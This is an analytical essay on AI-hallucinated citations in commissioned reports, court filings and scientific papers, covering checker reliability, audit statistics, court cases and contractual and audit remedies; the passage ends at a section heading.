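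*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are probably more tempting than others, but whatever the reason for a shared mistake, a checker that makes it too won't catch it.

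The overlap also appears in numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 when small models estimated quantities. If n estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent estimates:

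n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are therefore worth only 1.65 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2.

Neither study tested citations, but Demir tested whether models could choose the correct holding of a cited case. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. Accepting its answer only when a cheap model from Perplexity agreed cut this to 9.4%. This required more human review, because the two models disagreed or declined to choose in 12.7% of all passages even though the right holding was available.

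Halving the errors is a substantial improvement, but models with unrelated errors would have done better. Demir's figures imply that Perplexity's model picked a wrong holding in about 26% of passages. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in fewer than 5% of passages, and they would pick the same wrong holding in even fewer. Demir calls the combination "a cheap check, not a substitute" and says lawyers still have to read what they cite.

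Models share fewer errors when they invent references. Naser asked ten models for literature on the same topics. Of the titles that only one model suggested, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those suggested by two models and 95.6% of those suggested by three or more. Comparing several models' suggestions is therefore a reasonable way to filter out fabricated citations, but it doesn't show whether the real works support the writer's claim.

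Models may also favour their own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

Writing style may explain some of models' preference for their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made the selections. When a selection was labelled as the judge's own, the judge scored it higher, whether or not the label was true. A bare reference also carries little style, so this bias may matter less for a bibliography than for an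 argument. It still makes sense to hide who wrote the draft and to check it with a model from another company.

The checking model should also see the source itself, because a citation can affect its judgment. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that, on average across seven models, adding a citation to a claim increased hallucinations, even when the citation was real. The effect was smallest for legal claims, and in some models a fabricated citation reduced hallucinations.

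### Running a checker before delivery

Firms that check very little have strong reason to run these tools before delivery. A lookup takes seconds, and one that covered law books would probably have caught the two invented Crawford books in Deloitte's report. It would also have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

A clean result may lead people to skip reading the sources. Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland*, relied on AI tools to check his briefs and did not read the final versions. Skitka's flight simulator experiments suggest that other people would also check less with such tools.

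Suppose a draft contains five fabricated citations and five misrepresented sources. An automated checker catches all the fabrications but none of the misrepresentations, while a careful reader catches 70% of each.

| Before delivery | False citations left |
|---|---|
| No check | 10 |
| Checker only | 5 |
| Careful reader only | 3 |
| Checker and careful reader | 1.5 |

Buying the checker halves errors at a firm that previously didn't check its citations. But if a firm had been reading its sources carefully and stops once it has the checker, its errors increase. If it keeps reading but less carefully, the checker still reduces errors as long as readers catch more than 40% of the misrepresented sources.

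The remaining errors would also be harder for outsiders to find. An invented book title first made Chris Rudge suspicious of Deloitte's report. If a checker had removed the invented books and left the misquoted judgment, Rudge might have had no reason to look further.

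## How many errors nobody catches

Outsiders can find errors only in documents they can read, so the known cases are a biased sample. Court filings and government reports are mostly public and cite sources that anyone can look up, and the ones in the news had a reader with a reason to check them. Confidential consultancy work usually has none of these features. For example, advice on whether to buy a competitor may be a set of slides for the board, with figures from interviews and the client's own accounts, and no opposing lawyer or reporter is likely to see it.

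Collecting more scandals cannot show how common AI errors are in commissioned reports. As an invented example, suppose consultancies write 1,000 published reports and 10,000 confidential ones in a year, and 5% of each kind contain a fabricated citation. If outsiders find a fifth of the bad published reports and none of the bad confidential ones, the public learns about 10 bad reports out of 550. It would learn about the same 10 if the confidential reports had no fabricated citations, although there would then be only 50 bad reports in total.

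A better method is to check every document in a large collection, whether or not anybody suspects errors in it. Nobody appears to have done this for consultancy reports, but a team mainly from Cornell and Berkeley has done it for scientific papers.

### An audit of 2.5 million papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers four collections of papers. Three contain preprints, which researchers post online before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth is a random 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

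The researchers first searched two scholarly indexes for each reference's title and matched 95.1% of them. After removing non-academic entries and correcting misread titles, they searched Google Scholar for the rest. They counted any reference they still couldn't find as unmatched.

Some unmatched references are real works that the search missed. The search also missed real works cited in papers written before ChatGPT, and the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers therefore used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to hallucination. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% are now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%.

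| Collection | Papers checked | References hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For the whole of 2025, the estimate is 146,932 hallucinated citations, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December.

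The true number is probably higher. The method counts only titles that do not exist, so it misses real titles with invented authors. It also misses hallucinated titles that several papers have copied, because it accepts any title cited that often, even if the work is missing. The method could overcount if the indexes have fallen behind on recent publications. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references, which slow indexing would not easily explain.

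The audit also tested whether arXiv's moderators catch hallucinated references. In 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected, such references were about 4.5 times as common as in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations passed moderation. This isn't surprising, because the moderators do not systematically check reference lists and probably rejected many of the manuscripts for other faults.

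Journals did little better at catching hallucinated citations. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references. Peer reviewers, editors and the papers' own authors had left 85.3% of the hallucinated citations in place.

Most affected papers contained only a few false references among many sound ones. *HalluCitation Matters* found the same pattern in 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. At least 295 contained an invented reference, 20 of them from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In two-thirds of the 295, the automated search flagged only one or two entries. A spot check will usually miss errors this sparse. If one of a paper's 40 references is false, a reader who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

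### How far the audit applies to commissioned reports

The audit's researchers expect the same errors to be more common, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected in government reports, legal filings and corporate documents than in science. They point out that science has comprehensive indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. They did not measure errors in any of the non-scientific documents.

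Their argument is convincing about detection but less so about frequency. SSRN's subjects are the closest to those of consultancy reports, and its rate was about five times arXiv's, which supports their argument. But only about 0.2% of the citations in Butler Snow's audited court filings were false, which is similar to the lowest rates in the table. Butler Snow is only one law firm, though, and lawyers risk penalties that consultants do not.

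Applying the rates from scientific papers doesn't help much either. In a report with 140 references, the chance of at least one hallucinated citation would be 32% at the PubMed Central rate and 93% at the SSRN rate. Both figures assume that errors occur independently, and would be lower if errors cluster. The data end in August 2025, and the number of court cases fell during 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

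The 85.3% does not measure how often a consultancy's internal review fails. Authors post a preprint when they consider it finished, so they have already removed any errors they caught in their drafts. A consultancy's reviewers see the draft earlier, and their employer pays them to check it.

### Estimating what two checkers missed

A client with a single report can estimate the number of undiscovered errors by having two people check it separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. The second checker found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If the second checker also found half of all the errors in the report, the total must be twice 15, or 30. In general:

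estimated total = (first checker's finds × second checker's finds) / finds in common

The two checkers together found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find an error the first checker found than one the first checker missed. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find, so the two lists overlap more than they would under that assumption, and the estimate is too low. The table shows a report with 40 errors that would produce the same two lists.

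| | Errors | First checker finds | Second checker finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 16 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard errors | 24 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The client would still calculate 30 errors and expect 5 unseen ones, but there would be 15, nearly all of them hard to find.

The estimate leaves out errors that neither checker looks for. If two people confirm only that each source exists, they may both find the same ten fabricated citations. The formula then gives a total of ten errors, with none left to find, even if the report also misrepresents many real sources. Two language models would also be a poor pair, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The client would do better with two people who work differently, such as a librarian and a subject specialist, but should still treat the result as a minimum.

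### Rulings that relied on invented cases

Some errors do harm before anyone notices them. American judges often have one side's lawyer draft the orders they sign, and several have issued rulings that cited invented cases.

One of them concerned a divorce in Georgia. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband, who announced the divorce case in a published notice and obtained the divorce in July 2022. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. A DeKalb County judge refused in an order signed in May 2024, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

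A Georgia trial court's order relied on two cases that do not exist. According to the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have prepared the order too. Shahid pointed out the false cases on appeal. Lynch's reply ignored the point and cited 15 cases, 11 of which were fictitious or irrelevant. In June 2025, more than a year after the order, the appeal judges cancelled it, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most they could. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) says that hundreds of filings had probably included hallucinated cases by then, but that its author had never before seen a court say that a judge had included them.

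The California dispute over Joan Pablo Torres Campos's dog shows how an invented case can gain credibility as people repeat it. The appeal court's opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces the fictitious custody decision *Marriage of Twigg* to a Reddit article by a blogger. A friend sent the article to Torres's former partner, whose lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Bonar, cited the case. Torres's lawyer then copied the citation into the order she drafted for the court. Bonar cited the case again on appeal, and later said she had assumed that someone had already checked the citations in the official record. Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) gives this process its name.

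When Torres finally objected, Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was a real case and supplied two more references and an exact date for it, all false. The appeal judges ruled that the lower court had been wrong to rely on fictional cases, but in March 2026 they upheld its order because Torres's own lawyer had played a part in it.

In another California case, the judge repeated a citation to a non-existent case after the opposing lawyer had pointed out the error. A mother wanted a protective order for her son against his father, whose closing brief contained the citation. According to the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), the judge's ruling reproduced that part of the brief almost word for word, including a missing space. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026, about 17 months later, and sent the case to a different judge.

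Prosecutors have made these errors too. In September 2025, a Georgia judge denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. An assistant district attorney had largely drafted the order. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the state's Supreme Court describes nine citations in the order that were fictitious or did not support the point. The prosecutor then admitted to twelve more bad citations in her briefs. At least two bad citations in the order were not among the original nine, so the court's first search had been incomplete. The formula for two checkers would not work here, because the prosecutor had seen the court's list before she searched.

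All four rulings came under scrutiny because somebody appealed. Many people who lose in court cannot afford to appeal, so there are probably other orders with invented cases that no appeal judge has read. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that in *Lacey v. State Farm*, the retired judge Michael Wilner initially believed false citations and almost put them in an order.

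### Errors that a lookup cannot find

The ruling in *Contreras* also misstated the law. Under the ruling, abuse must put the victim in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, but the statute lists this as only one of four kinds of abuse. Checking that the section exists would not have revealed the mistake, which the mother's lawyer found by reading the section.

Wrong figures can be harder to expose. One of the PwC Middle East reports that GPTZero examined gives a statistic about 60% of electric vehicle owners in the United States, and neither of its two cited sources contains the number. GPTZero could show that the claim lacked support, but somebody would have to find or conduct a survey to show that it was false.

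Vague writing can make this kind of check harder. Another PwC report has 17 references, seven of which are not attached to any claim, and GPTZero found its case studies on Singapore and Colombia too vague to verify easily. Removing the footnotes altogether leaves outsiders even less to look up. If AI invents the results of a consultancy's own interviews, outsiders may have no published source to compare them with.

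An error in the analysis may not show up in the references. Suppose a health ministry employs 10,000 nurses and asks a consultancy how many will still be working there in ten years. If 2% leave each year, about 8,170 will remain. If an AI tool uses 3% by mistake, the answer is about 7,370, and the ministry plans to recruit about 800 nurses too many. Both rates look plausible, and every source in the report may be real. To find the mistake, a reader would need the staffing records and the calculation, which outsiders rarely have.

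Citations are the easiest part of a report to audit because they can be checked against an index. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* notes that no such index exists for the factual claims in a policy memo. A report with false references may well have other errors, but nobody has measured how often the two occur together in commissioned work.

### Telling AI errors from human ones

The audit of scientific papers did not depend on identifying which errors came from AI. In the earlier example, where the unmatched rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, AI accounts for four of every nine unmatched references, but nothing shows which four. Accusing a particular author therefore requires better evidence.

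The author may have copied the error from a source that people normally trust. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist. More than one real paper has cited it. In another case, a wrong identifier for a real paper spread to hundreds of later citations. The researchers therefore recommend against automatic penalties, although they add that authors who copied these errors evidently had not consulted the original source.

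GPTZero's rules for telling human citation errors from AI ones are a reasonable starting point. It treats spelling mistakes, wrong footnote numbers and incomplete web addresses as human, and invented co-authors or a blend of two real titles as signs of AI. It considers repeated details ambiguous, since citation software can produce them. GPTZero says its checker flags any citation it cannot verify online, so a flag alone should not count as an accusation.

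It also helps to ask whether the producer's explanation could account for the error. CloudLex, which sells software to law firms, describes a lawyer who denied using AI and blamed a working document that mixed copied excerpts with summaries and paraphrases. Someone using such a document could easily mistake a paraphrase for a quotation, but that would not explain a case with an invented name, court and date.

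A chatbot's answer about whether a text is AI-generated is much weaker evidence. Reason, the magazine that hosts The Volokh Conspiracy, lists a lawsuit that accused an arbitrator of handing a decision over to AI. The accusation was based partly on an answer from ChatGPT that the decision was probably AI-generated. The court dismissed the claim on procedural grounds without deciding whether the accusation was true.

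Denying AI use can make a lawyer's position worse. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court case, a barrister who had cited fake cases denied that AI had created them. The court found her explanation incoherent, according to 11KBW (2025), whose barrister represented others involved. Hausfeld's *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA* says the court saw two possibilities: she had included fake cases deliberately, which would be contempt of court, or she had used AI despite her denial. That reasoning is sound for fake cases that exist nowhere else, but it would have been unfair to someone who had found *Twigg* on Reddit.

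Experienced readers sometimes infer AI use correctly from the type of error. After Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew their faulty rulings in July 2025, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said she was "almost certain" AI was responsible. In ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, she explained that she had never heard of a judge or law clerk making up a case. Both judges later confirmed that their staff had used AI.

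The judges' letters also show why "human error", the explanation Accenture gave for its faulty citations, does not rule out AI. Neals used the same phrase to explain the release of his decision. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had earlier called the mistakes "clerical" because they came from a failure to confirm information, not from faulty legal reasoning. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person should have caught what the AI got wrong. But the judges gave these accounts only after a senator asked for them.

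## Which rules, contracts and audits make checking happen

Checking benefits the producer financially when it costs less than p × r × q × L, where p is the chance of a serious error, r is the share of errors a check removes, q is the chance that an outsider finds an error that remains, and L is the producer's loss if an outsider does. Courts and governments have mostly responded to AI errors by increasing the producer's loss (L) or by putting a duty to check in writing. The remedies with experimental support work by increasing the chance that an outsider finds the error (q).

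### Promises by the person who signs

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and the rule change issued with it, anyone who signs a document filed in a Florida court from 15 June 2026 represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. A judge can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court also told several of the state's circuits to stop requiring their own AI disclosures, which had all differed slightly.

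The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar rule in June. Its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have anyone who signs a filing represent that they verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, after a comment period. The rule's commentary excludes disputes about how to interpret a real case, so a lawyer who badly overstates what a real case supports may not violate the rule.

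Critics say that such promises repeat duties lawyers already have. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, lawyers who sign a filing have long certified that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) counts at least 300 judges with orders on AI disclosure or certification, and argues that the orders "change paperwork, not practice". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certificate of its own but dropped the idea. Texas Lawbook had published the objection that the certificate was largely redundant and might start side disputes about who had used AI.

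Experiments on accountability give a better reason to doubt that the judges' orders work than the critics' main evidence does. In those experiments, neither pilots nor journal reviewers reliably checked more carefully when they had to answer for the result. The critics mainly point out that cases kept rising after judges issued the orders, which is weak evidence because AI use was rising too.

But the critics overlook that the new promises about authorities in Florida and Texas are not limited to what the signer knows or believes. In Florida, signers vouch for the grounds of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". A lawyer who honestly trusts a colleague's citations, as William Cranford did at Butler Snow, would therefore make a false representation if those citations were false. Texas would also stop requiring a judge to find that a filing was both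 groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass. These changes make a penalty more likely once somebody finds the error, which raises L on average.

They probably don't raise it enough. For the brief with 20 citations, checking costs $1,000, p is 50% and r is 90%. Even if outsiders found every error and half of those discoveries led to a $3,000 fine, far more than do now, the check would save at most $675 in expected fines. Neither rule makes discovery more likely.

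Disclosing AI use could tell the reader which documents to examine. A Texas local rule published by Texas Courts makes signers list the AI programs they used, under penalties of perjury. However, a filer who doesn't disclose AI use draws no extra attention, and the court learns of the omission only if somebody finds an error anyway. Disclosure also stops being informative once nearly everybody uses AI. Outright bans are no easier to enforce. Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois forbids drafting memoranda with AI, but Ryan Walter points out in the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) that a lawyer could research with a chatbot and then write the memorandum by hand, still citing fake cases.

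Florida is a good place to test this because its rule took effect on a known date, 15 June. Someone could check a random sample of filings from before and after that date, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Proof that arrives with the document

Another approach is to make the producer supply the source. The National Law Review's 2025 proposal would require every legal citation in an electronic filing to include a working link to an official site or a reputable database. Walter proposes that lawyers attach an "authentication folder" with a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the folder with the citations and reject the filing if a case were missing.

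Under either rule, the producer would no longer decide whether to look up a source, and so could not gamble on a low p or q. Either rule would also make checking faster for everyone else. Looking up 140 references takes over four and a half hours at two minutes each, but only 35 minutes if the links work and each takes 15 seconds to open.

When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* demanded copies of the cited cases, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had made up. Walter writes that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text, but a system that only compared the filing with the folder might have accepted these excerpts. To catch them, it would have to compare the copies with an independent database, and free databases lack some real decisions.

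Links can also be broken or fake, as almost all the addresses in EY Canada's table of sources were, so somebody has to open them. In the Anthropic case the link was right but the title and authors were wrong, so the system would also have to check those details against the linked source. Neither a link nor a copy proves that a source supports the claim. Sources that didn't support the claim were the problem in more than two-fifths of the court matters on the public tracker that Demir cites.

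Two exceptions would further weaken the National Law Review's model rule. It exempts people without lawyers, who make up most of the known cases. It also lets a judge excuse any party who certifies that the firm's office technology makes compliance an undue burden, which would suit the small practices that account for most of the cases involving lawyers.

New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, comes closest to such a rule. Since 2020 it has required links to documents on the court's docket, and its judges can also require links to cases and statutes. There seem to be no figures on whether the links reduced false citations.

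Courts could also screen filings themselves, as Liu and colleagues recommend. They point to a Stanford and Los Angeles County project that uses AI to look for defects in default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit, though that tool was not built to verify citations. In *AI Detection*, eCourtDate, which sells software to courts, advertises a product that checks citations as filings arrive and sends anything doubtful to a person. No court appears to have published results from such screening.

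It makes sense to let a person decide whether to reject a flagged brief. In the Princeton test, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 6.4% of sound citations. If its mistakes were independent, about 73% of briefs with 20 sound citations would get at least one flag. Rejecting them automatically would soon bring the court to a halt.

A client can demand a source folder without waiting for a court rule. The producer should already have the sources, although copyright may prevent it from sharing copies of some articles. The standard AI terms that Australia and the United States have introduced since the Deloitte affair do not require a source folder.

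### What Australia changed after Deloitte

Australian departments buy most consultancy work through the Management Advisory Services Panel, a list of approved suppliers run by the Department of Finance. The Australian Government's *Appendix A*, which lists the commitments in its plan for AI in the public service, required these suppliers to start declaring any planned use of AI by the end of 2025. Finance's guide to the panel had a section on this by November 2025. In the plan, the government also promised contract clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

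Finance explained the new terms in a notice released as *FOI 25-26/174*. When a department asks for quotes, it now chooses whether to allow AI. If it does, the supplier must describe which systems it will use and how. The supplier may then use only the approved systems, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

Deloitte (2025) told Finance that just before delivering its welfare report, the team gave its AI tools a complete source list and the draft citations, and instructed them to complete the citations according to a style guide. The team used both ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house system. The employment department had approved only a tool for analysing code, so this use would be a clear breach of contract under the new terms.

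The duty to check quality looks much weaker. Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had learned to review AI output against the source material, and that a review had corrected some errors and missed others. If so, Deloitte had already done what the new clause requires. A client can't tell a careful review from a quick glance unless it demands evidence, such as a log of who opened each source and which passage they relied on.

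The records might provide some of that evidence if the client can still get them. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* discusses a separate set of government clauses, which require the supplier to provide records only while it is using AI on the job. The law firm suggests considering a longer duty. A client would need one if it learned of an error six months after delivery.

### Holding back money and future work

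A client can make the penalty for errors more certain by paying later. The Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) recommends paying in stages, and Finance's order form prompts departments to do so. Deloitte's contract had a final instalment, but its client department paid it before anyone found the errors.

If the department had instead kept the last fifth of the fee for 60 days after publication, it would still have held that money when Chris Rudge made his discovery, which came within 49 days of the date on Deloitte's report. The errors in Deloitte's Newfoundland report took about six months to emerge, so a 60-day hold would have ended too early. A longer hold allows time for more errors to be found, but it is hard on small firms that need the cash, and suppliers will probably charge for the delay.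 It also achieves nothing if nobody checks the references in the meantime.

Losing future work would cost a large firm far more than losing an instalment. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) values Deloitte's contracts with the employment department since 2021 at almost A$25 million. If a fifth of that is profit, which is a guess, the firm makes about A$1.1 million a year from the department. Losing that one department's work for 14 months would then cost about A$1.3 million, enough for a full check of the welfare report to pay for itself even with p at 5% and q at 10%.

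The Australian Department of Finance can go further and suspend a supplier from the whole panel. *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), its briefing for a Senate hearing, describes how it suspended the research firm McNair yellowSquares for just over a year after misconduct by an employee. The firm improved its training and data validation, put GPS tracking on staff devices and introduced spot checks by supervisors. The suspension evidently led to some checking, though nobody measured whether the firm's data improved.

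Deloitte is harder to suspend. Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the panel in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Finance's own list of large consultancy contracts for that half-year includes one that pays Deloitte A$9.1 million for property advice. Suppliers know that a government will hesitate to ban a firm it depends on.

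Other departments may also never hear about a bad report. The Department of Finance tells them to try to resolve a problem with the supplier before reporting it, which is sensible for a late invoice but could mean a fabricated citation is never reported. Three reports to the Senate on consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers, but they cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, so they left out Deloitte's A$440,000 review. A draft policy would give government buyers a register of technology suppliers with confirmed serious failures. The consultation asked whether to extend the policy to other contracts. Extending it would probably improve consultancy reports more than adding another clause about AI.

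The American government has focused on AI systems that agencies buy. Its General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, introduced an AI clause on 19 October 2026. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses language models only in its internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A consultancy that drafts a report with its own chatbot would therefore usually be exempt.

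### What insurers exclude

Insurance normally reduces the producer's own loss from a mistake (L), because the insurer pays part of it. Suppliers on the Australian panel must hold at least A$2 million of professional indemnity cover per occurrence. If a policy excluded claims involving AI, the producer would bear that loss instead.

The exclusion introduced in January 2026 has a limited effect on consultancies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes it as an optional form from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers. According to Fenwick, it applies to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage. Firms usually buy separate cover for bad professional advice.

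The insurer Berkley wrote a more relevant, "absolute" AI exclusion for several products, including errors and omissions insurance, the American name for cover against professional mistakes (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). It is unclear how many consultancies or law firms have accepted such terms. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

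Clients seem better off when insurers charge extra to cover AI errors than when they exclude them. An insurer that covers AI errors has a reason to ask how the firm checks its citations, and could offer a discount for good records. An exclusion may leave clients with nothing if the firm can't afford to pay them itself. If the policy still covers human mistakes, the firm could also gain a great deal of money by blaming a person for an AI error, and outsiders usually can't prove otherwise.

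### How many citations to audit

A client who wants to raise q can do so directly by checking some citations. In a random audit, somebody other than the producer picks the citations by chance after delivery. If a share f of the citations is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false citation is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If each citation has a probability f of being faulty, the probability that all k citations an auditor checks are sound is (1 − f)^k. The auditor therefore finds at least one faulty citation with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

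| Citations checked | 10% are false | 2% are false | 0.2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

The formula treats the pool of citations as very large. For a report with 140 references, the chance of finding a false one is slightly higher. Checking 20 would reveal at least one false citation 90% of the time if 14 were false, and 37% of the time if three were. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false citation they check. An auditor who recognises only 70% of them would find at least one 77% of the time in the 10% column, instead of 88%.

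Checking twenty citations at ten minutes each costs about A$830 at A$250 an hour. If a department audited one report in five this way, it would spend an average of A$167 per report. If a tenth of a bad report's references are false, the audits alone would give a q of about 18%. That is above the 13% at which a full check was worth its cost to Deloitte, assuming p is 50% and the refund is the only loss. The audits would therefore give the supplier a financial reason to spend A$5,800 on a full check.

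When only 2% of citations are false, the same audit gives a q of less than 7%. Auditing half of all reports would raise q to 17%, for about A$420 per report. Checking 60 citations in one report out of five would cost more, A$500, and raise q to only 14%. Auditors should therefore spread their effort across many reports.

Finding no errors in a sample of citations is only weak evidence that a report is sound. If 20 randomly chosen citations are all correct, as many as 14% of the report's citations could still plausibly be false. Audits work mainly by making producers more careful because they know they may be checked, so the contract should say what happens if even one false citation is confirmed. A reasonable consequence would be a full independent check at the producer's expense.

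Audits can cover confidential reports, which scholars and reporters never see. But an audit checks only the sources a report cites, so a producer who expects one may cite fewer. The client can prevent this by requiring a source for every factual claim. The auditor also has to read the sources, or producers will learn that they can cite real but irrelevant ones without being caught.

Evidence that audits change behaviour comes from other fields. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate their actual cost. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.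 Some money still went missing, and villagers stealing materials differ from consultants skipping a tedious task. But the auditors worked for the government, and the villages had not chosen them.

### Who pays the auditor

A client learns little from an audit if the auditor depends on the producer for the next job. The best test of this comes from Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and sent the results to the state regulator.

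For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced return visits to some factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

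Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one. Their skill and equipment were the same under both, so the incentives must have made the difference.

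The factories' average emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of factories under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. It reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear. Gujarat later made the random assignment of auditors official policy.

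The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks mattered most. Repeat checks may be the easiest to copy, because two people can look up the same citation and usually agree on whether the source exists, just as two engineers can measure the same chimney. They will disagree more often about whether a source supports a claim. Paying auditors for agreement could then encourage them to flag only the obvious errors.

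Audits after AI scandals have so far been more like Gujarat's old system, in which firms chose and paid their own auditors. Butler Snow chose and paid the law firm that re-checked its citations. Deloitte's own Chief Risk Officer directed the review of its welfare report. McNair commissioned the investigation that traced its problems to one employee. All three reviews may have been thorough, but clients have to trust that they were.

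Having the client hire the auditor is an improvement, but it is not enough when the official who commissioned a report doesn't want to hear that it is bad. Australia could pay for more independent checks out of the 1% fee that Finance already charges departments on what they spend through the panel. The fee on a A$440,000 report is A$4,400, and checking 20 citations in every such report would cost less than a fifth of that. Finance could choose the reports and assign the checkers at random, with no say for the department that bought the report.

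### Paying people who find errors

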